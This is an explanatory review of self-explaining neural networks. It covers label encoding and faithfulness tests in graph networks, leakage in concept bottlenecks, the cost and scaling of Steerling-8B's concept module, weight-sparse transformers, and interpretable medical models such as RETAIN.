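A network that predicts only from a selected part of its input can still fail to reveal its reasons, because the choice of part can itself carry information. Suppose a friend reads a restaurant review and can show you only one word of it, from which you have to guess whether the review is good. If you have agreed that "the" means good and "and" means bad, you will always be right. Someone watching would see that your answer depends on the word, but would learn nothing about the restaurant from it.

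Researchers call this label encoding. The choice of explanation signals the answer, even though the explanation's content is irrelevant to the task. The code doesn't have to be set in advance, because training adjusts the part that selects the explanation together with the part that predicts the answer, and rewards any code that leads to right answers.

### Green for no, violet for yes

Azzolin and colleagues, who also proposed the extension sufficiency test (EST), gave a very clear example in 2026. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node without any links. The task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The following network gets every graph right:

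1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier answers "yes" if it receives the violet node and "no" if it receives the green one.

Every graph contains both of these nodes, so knowing that a graph has a violet node doesn't help anyone answer the question. The extractor has already computed the answer from other nodes, which the explanation leaves out. Yet the explanation is intrinsic by Gao and colleagues' criterion, because replacing violet with green would change the output. It is also necessary, since the classifier can't make its prediction without it.

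The theorem behind the example concerns an anchor set, a set of nodes that appear in every graph, with one node for each class. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the extractor marks each node as clearly selected or clearly not, selecting at least one. Under these assumptions, a network that signals each class with its own anchor node reaches the lowest possible loss in five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN.

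With GSAT's usual settings, selecting a single green node adds 0.36β to the loss, where β is the strength of the penalty. Selecting the 20 blue and 30 red nodes that decide the answer would add 17.8β.

Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to larger patterns that needn't occur in every graph. Each graph only has to contain a pattern that stands for its class and is no larger than the real reason. The code is also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet works equally well. Two perfectly accurate networks could therefore give the same node as the explanation for opposite answers.

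### What ordinary training produces

The theorem shows that such solutions exist and that the loss does not penalise them, but not that training will produce them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three designs with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour short explanations. For example, they limited DIR's explanations to 1% or 10% of the nodes. They used the red and blue graphs, handwritten digits converted into graphs, molecules that may cause mutations, and sentences from film reviews, each with one comma and one full stop added.

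The table shows some of the results. The percentages are averages over several training runs, but the descriptions of the explanations mostly come from single runs.

| Network and data | Accuracy | What the explanation highlighted | EST rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue | 99% | Green and violet for "no", nothing for "yes" | 87% |
| DIR, red and blue | 98% | Violet for "no", usually one blue node for "yes" | 70% |
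| SMGNN, digits | 87% | Background pixels | 100% |
| DIR, film reviews | 83% | Punctuation and words such as "and" | 50% |
| GSAT, digits | 95% | The digit and some background | 2% |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83% | Emotional words | 4% |

SMGNN highlighted words such as "worst" and "preachy" in film reviews, but highlighted the background when it classified digits. So a design that gives sensible explanations on one dataset can't be trusted to do so on another. Azzolin and colleagues say practitioners can't control which outcome they get.

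Some failures are harder to spot than an explanation that selects green and violet nodes. On the red and blue graphs, one GSAT run selected roughly one red node for "no" and one blue node for "yes". Those colours are relevant, but a single node doesn't show that the network has to compare the totals. EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations on this task.

The experiment shows that label encoding can arise unintentionally. Because the researchers deliberately favoured short explanations, it doesn't show how common the problem is under developers' usual settings.

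### How well tests detect it

A developer can also deliberately make a network give misleading explanations, whether subgraphs or attention weights. Azzolin and colleagues used such graph networks as a benchmark because they knew in advance that the explanations were unfaithful. A good metric should reject as many of these explanations as possible.

EST restores random pieces of the graph around the explanation and takes the largest change in output instead of the average, so many harmless alterations don't dilute the effect of one that matters. Azzolin and colleagues allowed up to 50 alterations per graph for every metric. In sufficiency tests, they counted an explanation as rejected if any alteration changed the answer or left the network's prediction very uncertain. The ranges below cover the three designs.

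| Metric | Red and blue | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The green node shows why the older metrics fail. Fid− deletes everything else, including all the red and blue nodes. Blue nodes then don't outnumber red ones, so the answer is still "no" and the explanation looks sufficient. Fid+ deletes the green node, which removes the classifier's signal, so the explanation also looks necessary. RFid− deletes only edges, so the node counts stay the same.

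Suf matches EST on digits and molecules, but it is too strict to be useful. When Azzolin and colleagues tested the metrics on explanations that contained everything the networks needed, Suf rejected 35–93% of them, compared with 1–7% for EST.

EST's rate of about one half on the red and blue graphs probably comes from how it samples. It keeps each node that is outside the explanation with probability one half, so a color with a large majority almost always stays in the majority. With 22 red and 20 blue nodes, about a third of the samples have more blue nodes than red, so 50 attempts will almost certainly include one. With 60 red and 20 blue, blue outnumbers red in only about one in 700,000 samples.

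Taking more samples helps some metrics, but only to a limited extent. For GSAT on this task, the rejection rate rose to about 65% with up to 1,000 alterations, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%. Trying every combination would expose the green node in any graph that contains a blue one, because one combination leaves out all the red nodes, but this is impractical for large graphs. An auditor who suspected that colour mattered could delete all the red nodes instead.

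A rate of 50% or 65% is ample for an auditor judging a network from hundreds of graphs, because EST rejects so few sufficient explanations, but it gives little protection to someone who has to decide whether to believe one particular explanation.

### Concept scores that contain more than their names

The explanation from a concept bottleneck can also miss the reason for a prediction. Suppose a network gives two birds scores of 0.91 and 0.97 for "red wings". A user reads both as "yes", but the classifier may have learned to associate 0.97 with a particular species. Mahinpei and colleagues were among those who described this problem, called leakage, in 2021.

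*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design allows leakage because training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept.

One of their datasets, Shapes3D, shows simple objects in coloured rooms. The network had to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which carry little information about shape. Two variants that more strictly limit what passes from the concepts to the classifier were right only 29.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four shapes. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 100%, so its scores for colour and size must have encoded the shape too, much as the green and violet nodes encode the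 majority.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for the information that a score contains about the image beyond its own concept. They call the result a minimal concept bottleneck. For a yes-or-no concept, the score has a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty for each score is

γ × ½ × (score − target)²

where γ sets its strength. If two birds with red wings have scores of 3.5 and 2.5, each incurs a penalty of 0.125γ, so the network gains by giving both a score of 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, which makes small differences between them hard for the classifier to use.

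To measure leakage, the researchers withheld some features, such as wall colour, from the concept list. They then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these features beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one using the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalized | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalized |
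|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (images of objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the leakage from the simple images but hardly any of it from CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The scores still predicted their own concepts about as well as before, and accuracy on birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

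Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of task accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that the classifier relies less on undeclared information. This is reasonable on Shapes3D, where the listed concepts aren't enough to reach 100% accuracy. But a developer who needs an accurate model has to find better concepts or give the classifier the missing information openly. They suggest adding a separate variable for it, which would be a residual channel like the one in Steerling-8B.

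The leakage measure can also miss the most important leak. With the weakest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The scores had lost almost all information about the withheld colours but still encoded the shape. A more direct check is to compare the network's accuracy with the highest accuracy achievable from the true concept labels.

Leakage also undermines the main practical benefit of concept bottlenecks, that users can correct the predicted concepts. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones, the ordinary bottleneck sometimes made more errors as the number of corrections grew. Overwriting a score also erases the hidden information the classifier had learned to use. Minimal bottlenecks with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections.

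### Redundant and unstable explanations

Pressure for short explanations encourages codes, but too little pressure lets irrelevant material in. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study of this problem by some of the same researchers. The 2025 study found that developers often set the penalty for longer explanations too low because they choose its strength by accuracy on held-out data. Graphs also differ, which makes it hard for one setting to suit them all.

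EST can't detect redundancy, because extra material doesn't make an explanation less sufficient. In Azzolin and colleagues' experiment, GSAT highlighted the entire sentence when classifying film reviews, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

Explanation Ensemble, proposed in the 2025 study, trains several networks independently and treats edges on which they disagree as unreliable. With five networks, this requires about 400% more computation. The method can remove edges chosen by accident, but an edge on which all the networks agree may still be irrelevant, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

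Another warning sign is self-inconsistency. If a graph network receives its own explanation as input, it may select different edges the second time. Tai and colleagues trace this to message passing. In a molecule, for example, the explanation gives some bonds less weight, which changes the states of nearby atoms, and this can change the scores of other bonds.

On datasets with known answers, the scores of important edges usually stay stable, while some unimportant edges' scores change. Tai and colleagues hypothesize that the network has learned a definite signal for or against some edges, and that the other edges get their scores mainly from their surroundings. In a test with SMGNN on artificial motifs, a very strong penalty made even the important edges depend on their surroundings, and accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%. This result fits the hypothesis, but the correlations behind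 the hypothesis come from one design on one simple dataset.

Their remedy, called self-denoising, runs the extractor twice and lowers the scores that changed:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change between the two runs)

Here η sets the strength, and any negative result becomes zero. Suppose an irrelevant bond scores 0.9 and then 0.4, while a relevant one scores 0.8 and then 0.78. With η = 1, their new scores are 0.45 and 0.78, so the relevant bond now ranks higher.

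Self-denoising brought the rankings closer to the known answers in all 16 combinations of design and dataset. The gains reached 3.9 points of AUC, but about half were under one point. The method adds only 4–6% to the computation, and combining it with Explanation Ensemble generally worked better than the ensemble alone. However, these gains are in plausibility, and the results for Fid− were mixed.

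A stable explanation can also be a code. If the network from the first example receives only its green node, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones and the extractor selects the green node again, so self-denoising would leave this explanation unchanged.

### Training against a code

Some text models select a passage and pass only that passage to a classifier. In 2019, Yu and colleagues noticed that a trivial pattern in the selected text could signal the answer, a failure known as label encoding. The punctuation that DIR selected from film reviews is a later example.

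Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the failure can arise whenever a selector and a predictor learn together. Their solution uses a predictor trained on random parts of many inputs, so it learns what each part reveals about the answer without being able to learn a code with the selector. If commas are equally common in good and bad reviews, this predictor gives a probability of 50% when it receives only a comma, even if the original classifier reliably treats the comma as "negative". Given "dreadful", it would predict a bad review with some confidence.

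Jethani and colleagues use this predictor to test existing explanations in EVAL-X and to train a new selector in REAL-X, where a private code gives the selector no advantage. This addresses the cause of the problem more directly than deleting parts of the input and observing how the original network's output changes.

But the method has limits. Azzolin and colleagues point out that removing random nodes can change the right answer for a graph. If a graph has three blue nodes and two red ones, removing two blue nodes leaves a red majority, but the training label is still blue. They also cite a 2024 study in which EVAL-X accepted explanations that only encoded the label. To address this, another 2024 study added a second model that measures how much the choice of explanation alone reveals about the label.

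Yu and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which a rival predictor predicts the answer from everything the explanation leaves out, and the selector has to make this difficult. A single green node would fail because the rival could still count all the red and blue nodes. But this also rewards the selector for including anything related to the answer, which can make explanations long and redundant. DIR uses a similar defence and still selected punctuation when Azzolin and colleagues limited it to 10% of the text. Even with this defence, a selector that can show only a few nodes can't reveal a majority.

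For questions like this, a different form of explanation, such as the linear part of the dual-channel network, may work better than a stricter selector.

Training a selector to match explanations marked by people is not a reliable remedy either. Azzolin and colleagues tested this on images of digits with two coloured patches whose colour also indicated the answer. The networks highlighted the digit almost perfectly and classified nearly every image correctly. When the researchers gave the patches another digit's colours, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN, although the explanations had not shown that the networks relied on the patches.

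## What does a built-in explanation cost, and how does the cost change as networks grow?

A self-explaining network needs extra parameters to produce its explanation, and a person then has to read it. In a larger network, the extra parameters can be a smaller share of the total, as the concepts in Steerling-8B would be, but there can also be more to read. Attention weights, for example, are already far too numerous to read, and larger models have more of them. Accuracy may also fall if the explanation restricts what the network can compute.

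### How much there is to read

An attention head computes one weight for every pair of positions in a text. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,000 tokens, this gives

32 × 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1 billion weights

If tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, the number of attention weights falls to about 512 million. Checking one weight per second without a break would take 16 years. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of weights. Steerling-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads and can take in 4,096 tokens at once, which comes to almost 9 billion weights.

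An additive model like the lender's is far easier to read because it has only one curve per feature. It gets harder to read if the outcome depends on features acting together. A model with 100 features has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and each pair needs a surface instead of a curve. A designer can keep only the strongest few pairs, but the model then can't use the rest.

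Steerling computes activations for 134,928 named and unnamed concepts at every token, or about 135 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Its later training cut this to the 160 strongest per token, and the software adds up each concept's contributions over a passage and ranks them, so a user can read only the top ten. The length of this list is a design choice and doesn't have to grow with the network. But shortening it moves whatever the omitted concepts would have supplied into the residual, unless the network learns to do without it.

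Learning the concept names also takes time. Reading all 33,732 concepts in the library at ten seconds each would take 94 hours, and up to 128 of the 160 concepts at each token don't come from the library.

### The parameters behind the concepts

For each named concept, Steerling stores one list of numbers for detecting it in the hidden state and another for representing it. Each list is as long as the hidden state, 4,096 numbers, so the named concepts need

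2 × 4,096 × 33,732 ≈ 276 million parameters

There are three times as many unnamed concepts, 101,196 in all. Storing a full list for each would take 101,196 × 4,096 ≈ 414 million parameters, and the model again needs two sets. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs reduce this with low-rank factorization. Instead of 4,096 numbers of its own, each unnamed concept gets 256 numbers, which specify a mixture of 256 shared vectors. One set then takes

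256 × (101,196 + 4,096) ≈ 27 million parameters

which is about 15 times fewer. Two sets take 54 million, so the whole concept module has about 330 million parameters.

The backbone (the transformer without the concepts) has 32 layers. With Steerling's settings, each layer has about 239 million parameters, most of them in the feed-forward network, so the backbone has about 7.65 billion. The concept module has 330 million, or 330 / (7,650 + 330) ≈ 4% of the total. Without factorization, it would have 1.1 billion parameters, or about 13%. Factorization saves parameters, but it also lowered the concept contribution in the smaller test model.

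The concept module's share depends heavily on the size of the network. For a fixed library, the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the backbone grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The table shows some of the models in the scaling study by Madsen and colleagues, with Steerling in the last row.

| Backbone parameters | Width | Layers | Added for concepts | Share of total |
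|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 320 | 6 | 74 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 768 | 10 | 104 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 1,280 | 17 | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 20 | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 3,840 | 24 | 313 million | 5% |
| 7.65 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 330 million | 4% |

From the first row to the last, the backbone grows about 830-fold, while the concept module grows only 4.5-fold. By the study's formula, the concepts' share of the training computation falls from about two thirds in the smallest model to about 3% in Steerling.

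### If the library has to grow

These percentages hold only if the same 33,732 named concepts are enough for a larger network. If the library keeps three unnamed concepts for every named one, each additional named concept adds about 9,700 parameters to Steerling. A library ten times as large would raise the module's share from 4% to 30%. A million named concepts would need 9.7 billion parameters, more than the backbone has. Madsen and colleagues say that they eventually want millions of concepts, though that figure includes unnamed ones.

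A larger backbone could support a larger library. In a network with a width of 16,384 and 100 layers of the same design, or about 380 billion parameters, the present library would take up 0.3% of the parameters. At Steerling's share of 4%, there would be room for around 480,000 named concepts. As a rule of thumb, the share stays constant if the library grows in proportion to width times depth. The number of parameters is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle at that size.

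It's less clear how large the library should be, because the scaling study used the same one for every model. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the number of unnamed concepts from three to five per named concept brought no measurable gain, but this is little evidence about how many named concepts are needed. A more capable model may distinguish several kinds of contract or infection where the library has a single label. If the library is fixed, the unnamed concepts or the residual have to carry those distinctions. The concept contribution might not fall, because it includes unnamed concepts. The relative cost of the explanation could therefore fall while the named concepts cover less of what the model has learned.

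### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concepts make a model worse at predicting text, and whether this effect grows with model size. They trained two families of ordinary language models, one that writes from left to right and one that uses diffusion, and two more families that add the concept module to these designs.

For each family they chose four compute budgets. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total amount of computation stayed about the same. A curve through the results shows which size does best for that budget. They then fitted the best losses to

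loss = a × Cᵅ

where C is the compute and a and α are fitted numbers. A lower loss means better predictions, so α is negative.

Adding concepts changed the scaling exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 in the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models. For the left-to-right models, this means that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 14.9% with concepts and by 12.9% without them. Madsen and colleagues claim that concepts cause a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents and no growing penalty. They don't conclude that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, although the exponents imply this if taken literally. They point out that the smallest concept models consist mostly of concept parameters and use them poorly, so their losses start unusually high and have further to fall.

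They also fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

loss = L∞ + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula fitted to the small models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats means Steerling gives the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than the formula predicted. The prediction was good, given that Steerling used about 250 times the compute of the largest budget in the study. The simpler formula was much further off, with a prediction of 2.25.

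### How strong is the case against a growing penalty?

An accurate prediction shows that models with concepts scale predictably, but they can still be worse than models without concepts. A direct test would need an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same data without concepts, but the comparisons between models with and without concepts cover only much smaller models.

The ordinary families cover budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 17, and the concept families cover 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰, a factor of 31. The study spans the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe only if one includes Steerling, which has no ordinary counterpart. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, so a penalty that appeared above 10²⁰ would not show up in the comparison.

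The estimates of L∞, the best achievable loss, are also very uncertain. For left-to-right models, the estimate fell from 1.86 to 1.19 when concepts were added, with a 90% interval of 0.49 to 1.59. For diffusion models, it fell from 2.66 to 1.94, with an interval of 0.14 to 2.47. It seems unlikely that an additional constraint lowers the best achievable loss by this much. The range of compute is probably too narrow to determine L∞. The exponents α have much tighter intervals, but they describe the slope within the range tested, where the shrinking share of concept parameters affects the result.

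The comparison also leaves out any drawback of switching to diffusion, because it measures only the effect of adding concepts to each design. Guide Labs chose diffusion over the usual left-to-right design partly for the sake of explanation, since it let them train with masks.

That switch caused at least one problem. In a 1-billion-parameter test, a schedule that masked more and more of the text during training did slightly better than a uniform one. But in the full run, scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to the heavy masking late in the run, and returned to the uniform schedule for mid-training.

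### Do the explanations improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also make the more surprising claim that explanations get better as models grow. In both families with concepts, models with larger compute budgets detected concepts better, had less overlap between named and unnamed concepts, had a larger concept contribution and matched names to words more closely. No single way to allocate a budget was best. Larger models detected and separated concepts better, while more training text mainly improved the match between names and words.

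These are Guide Labs' own measures, and training directly rewards some of them. The formulas that use compute alone explain between half and three quarters of the variation between models. Formulas that treat parameters and tokens separately fit better, but they change one of the conclusions. Steerling's overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. The compute-only formula predicted 2.16, so Madsen and colleagues present the result as better than expected. The formula that treats parameters and tokens separately predicted 0.62, which would make the same result much worse than expected.

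Steerling's training provides stronger evidence against simple extrapolation. The overlap stayed low for two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues trace this to the heavy masking, combined with a gradual switch from correct concept labels to the model's own predictions. The problem had not appeared in any of the small tests. The match between names and words also peaked at about 4 out of 5 in the first third of the run and later fell to 3.73.

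The overlap fell in mid-training but rose again with instruction tuning. Better measurements at larger budgets therefore don't guarantee that training a particular model further will improve its explanations.

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) draws Steerling's architecture as a diagram that corresponds to about 30 lines of code. This outside description should make the model easier to rebuild and check. Confirming the scaling results would still require another group to train the four families again, preferably with ordinary models at larger budgets.

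### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times more training compute. The table shows average scores, in percent, before and after instruction tuning. The two columns use different sets of tests, so a model's two scores aren't comparable.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
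| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

In the base comparison, Steerling scores 6.2 points, or about 10%, below the six peers' average of 57.8. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, the five remaining peers average 45.4, and the gap grows to 11.8 points, or 26%. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how Steerling would perform against models from its own year.

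The comparison also doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models differ in training data and compute. Data alone can make a large difference. Steerling's score on the school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 14% after pretraining to 44% after only 10 billion further tokens with a large share of mathematics. A model without concepts might have gained just as much.

The small test model without a residual gives a cleaner test of the trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Its HellaSwag score was lower, and its loss was clearly worse from the start of training and stayed worse. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual partly because they didn't know how this gap would change at a larger scale. The small penalty they report therefore applies to a design that lets some information bypass the concepts. It doesn't show that a model could put everything it uses into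 concepts, let alone named concepts, with an equally small penalty.

### The cost of labels

A concept library needs labels before training can start. Mistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, wrote the first tags for Steerling's library. Madsen and colleagues needed a model that would follow the required format millions of times, since an error rate of 1% would have spoiled almost half a million results. Some smaller models got stuck repeating themselves or returned the wrong number of fields.

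The smaller network that labelled the full training data has about 0.6 billion parameters. Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 2% of the operations used to train Steerling. The estimate excludes the first tagging step and the many automatic checks. Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 GPUs, or 161,000 GPU-hours. The compressed index that lets users search for similar training passages also takes up 808 gigabytes of disk space.

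Human checking is harder to scale. In a small study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. This is encouraging, but the ratings covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. Each concept received about six sets of ratings, so checking the whole library this way would take around 200,000 sets. This work grows in proportion to the library and, unlike the share of parameters, doesn't shrink as the network gets larger. Specialist concepts also need specialist raters.

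### Making the whole network sparse

Steerling's explanation adds little overhead partly because it leaves the 32 transformer layers unchanged. Making the layers themselves interpretable is more ambitious. One family of methods that attempts this is what Gao and colleagues call latent sparsity induction, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a prominent example.

In weight-sparse networks, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each unit keeps only a few connections. If every unit in an ordinary network receives input from 1,000 others, tracing one unit back through two layers means following 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million paths. If each unit keeps only ten inputs, there are 100 paths, few enough for a person to examine.

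*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measures the benefit of sparsity by pruning. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task, then counted the connections in what was left, which they call a circuit. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, models with a similar pretraining loss. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, but readers then have more connections to understand.

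Deleting a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both necessary and sufficient, which many of the explanatory subgraphs in graph networks were not.

Matching the models by loss makes the comparison of circuits fair, but it doesn't account for the extra weights or training that a model needs to reach the same loss when it can't use most of its weights. Setting weights to zero doesn't automatically save computation, because graphics processors work best when they multiply full matrices. Making the weights sparser also reduces what the model can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as keeping "some language modeling capability", which is a modest claim compared with Steerling's benchmark scores.

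This later work also tests the approach beyond the original circuits, by checking whether single weights have a meaning people can describe. It examines OpenAI's sparse model for computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes networks easier to read, partly with evidence from models that weren't in the original experiments.

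The work also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall figure easy to misread. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and people can explain half of the rest, then 99.5% of the weights count as explained, even though half of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. A weight can also take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so a description that fits one task may not fit another.

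Size is still a serious limitation. Pythia-70m has less than a hundredth of Steerling's parameters, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. If that is correct, nobody had released a weight-sparse model of that size by August 2026.

OpenAI's researchers try to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Simple linear maps, called bridges, translate between the hidden states of the two models at each layer. Training requires the combination to predict text well when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. A developer could then keep using the more capable dense model and study its sparse counterpart. However, the dense model doesn't need the sparse one to compute its output, so this would be a post-hoc explanation. Swapping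 layers does at least test whether the two models perform similar computations, which comparing only their final answers would not.

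## What have self-explaining networks shown in medicine, biology and forecasting?

The best-known self-explaining networks in medicine and biology are far smaller than Steerling-8B. Hospital staff want to know whether a model relies on sensible evidence, so they would be reassured if a heart failure model highlighted heart valve disease. A biologist looking for something new learns little from an explanation that repeats what is already known. An unexpected explanation could be a discovery or a mistake, and telling which usually requires an experiment.

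### A risk score for every visit and diagnosis

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network for health records three years before the dispute over attention in text, yet it avoids the main problem in that dispute. In an ordinary LSTM, every state mixes information from the whole sequence. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to calculate weights, and keeps the record of each visit separate:

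1. It represents each visit j by a list of numbers vⱼ, the sum of one fixed vector e for each diagnosis, drug or procedure code from that visit.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest, and the softmax turns its outputs into one weight αⱼ per visit.
3. A second recurrent network reads them in the same order and gives each number in vⱼ its own weight βⱼ, between −1 and 1.
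4. The model multiplies each vⱼ by its weights and adds up the results.
5. A last layer with weights w turns this sum into a score, and the logistic function turns the score into a risk.

Once the weights are fixed, everything else is multiplication and addition, so the score splits exactly into

contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ × (w₁βⱼ₁eₖ₁ + w₂βⱼ₂eₖ₂ + …)

Suppose each list has two numbers, w is (2, 1), and a recent visit has α = 0.6 and β = (0.5, 0.8). If the vector for heart valve disease is (1, 2), its contribution is 0.6 × (2 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 × 2) = 1.56. A skin disorder with the vector (1, −1), recorded at an old visit with α = 0.1 and the same β, contributes only 0.02.

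Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. It had to distinguish 3,884 patients who developed heart failure from 28,903 who didn't, using the preceding 18 months of medical codes. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on code counts. Making the network explainable therefore didn't reduce its accuracy, although RETAIN needed about three times as many passes through the training data as the ordinary network.

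The evidence for RETAIN's explanations is much weaker, because it comes from a single patient. This patient had skin problems for some time, then heart symptoms, then heart failure. RETAIN assigned small contributions to the codes for the skin problems and large ones to the codes for the heart symptoms, as a cardiologist would expect. It estimated the risk of heart failure at 24.7%, and the estimate fell to 9.0% when the researchers reversed the order of the visits.

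Choi and colleagues also added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the record, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. They say this suggests that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk. But the model only learned which records tend to precede a diagnosis, so it can't show what the drugs do.

In the same experiment, adding the drugs also lowered the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those codes hadn't changed. The formula treats α and β as fixed, but the recurrent networks recalculate both whenever the record changes. As with the B-cos graph networks, RETAIN's contributions therefore add up exactly but don't necessarily predict what would happen if a code were missing. A skin code with almost no contribution of its own could still affect the risk by changing the weights on other codes.

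### Which tissue led to the diagnosis?

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue. A digital scan of one slice can contain billions of pixels, and hospitals usually have a diagnosis for the whole scan but no labels for its parts. Developers therefore divide the scan into patches, often more than 10,000, and train a network to predict the diagnosis from all the patches together, a method called multiple instance learning.

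Ilse and colleagues introduced the standard attention design for pathology in 2018. It works like a text network with one layer of attention, but it uses image patches instead of words and encodes each patch separately. In text networks, attention agreed best with other measures of importance when the encoder didn't mix words, so attention heatmaps in pathology should have a good chance of being faithful.

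Researchers often check the heatmaps by eye. In *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, a study of liver cancer, two pathologists judged whether areas of high attention matched features such as tumour cells and dead tissue. They didn't know the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions. But this comparison measures how plausible the heatmaps are, and the study relies on the untested assumption that the patch with the most attention contributed most to the prediction.

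In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) tested faithfulness by removing patches in order of importance and recording the model's confidence in its original, correct prediction. The table shows the average area under this confidence curve for the attention design. A lower area is better because confidence should fall quickly once the important patches are gone.

| Ranking of patches | Breast cancer spread | Type of lung cancer | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
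|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention weight | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| One patch at a time | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

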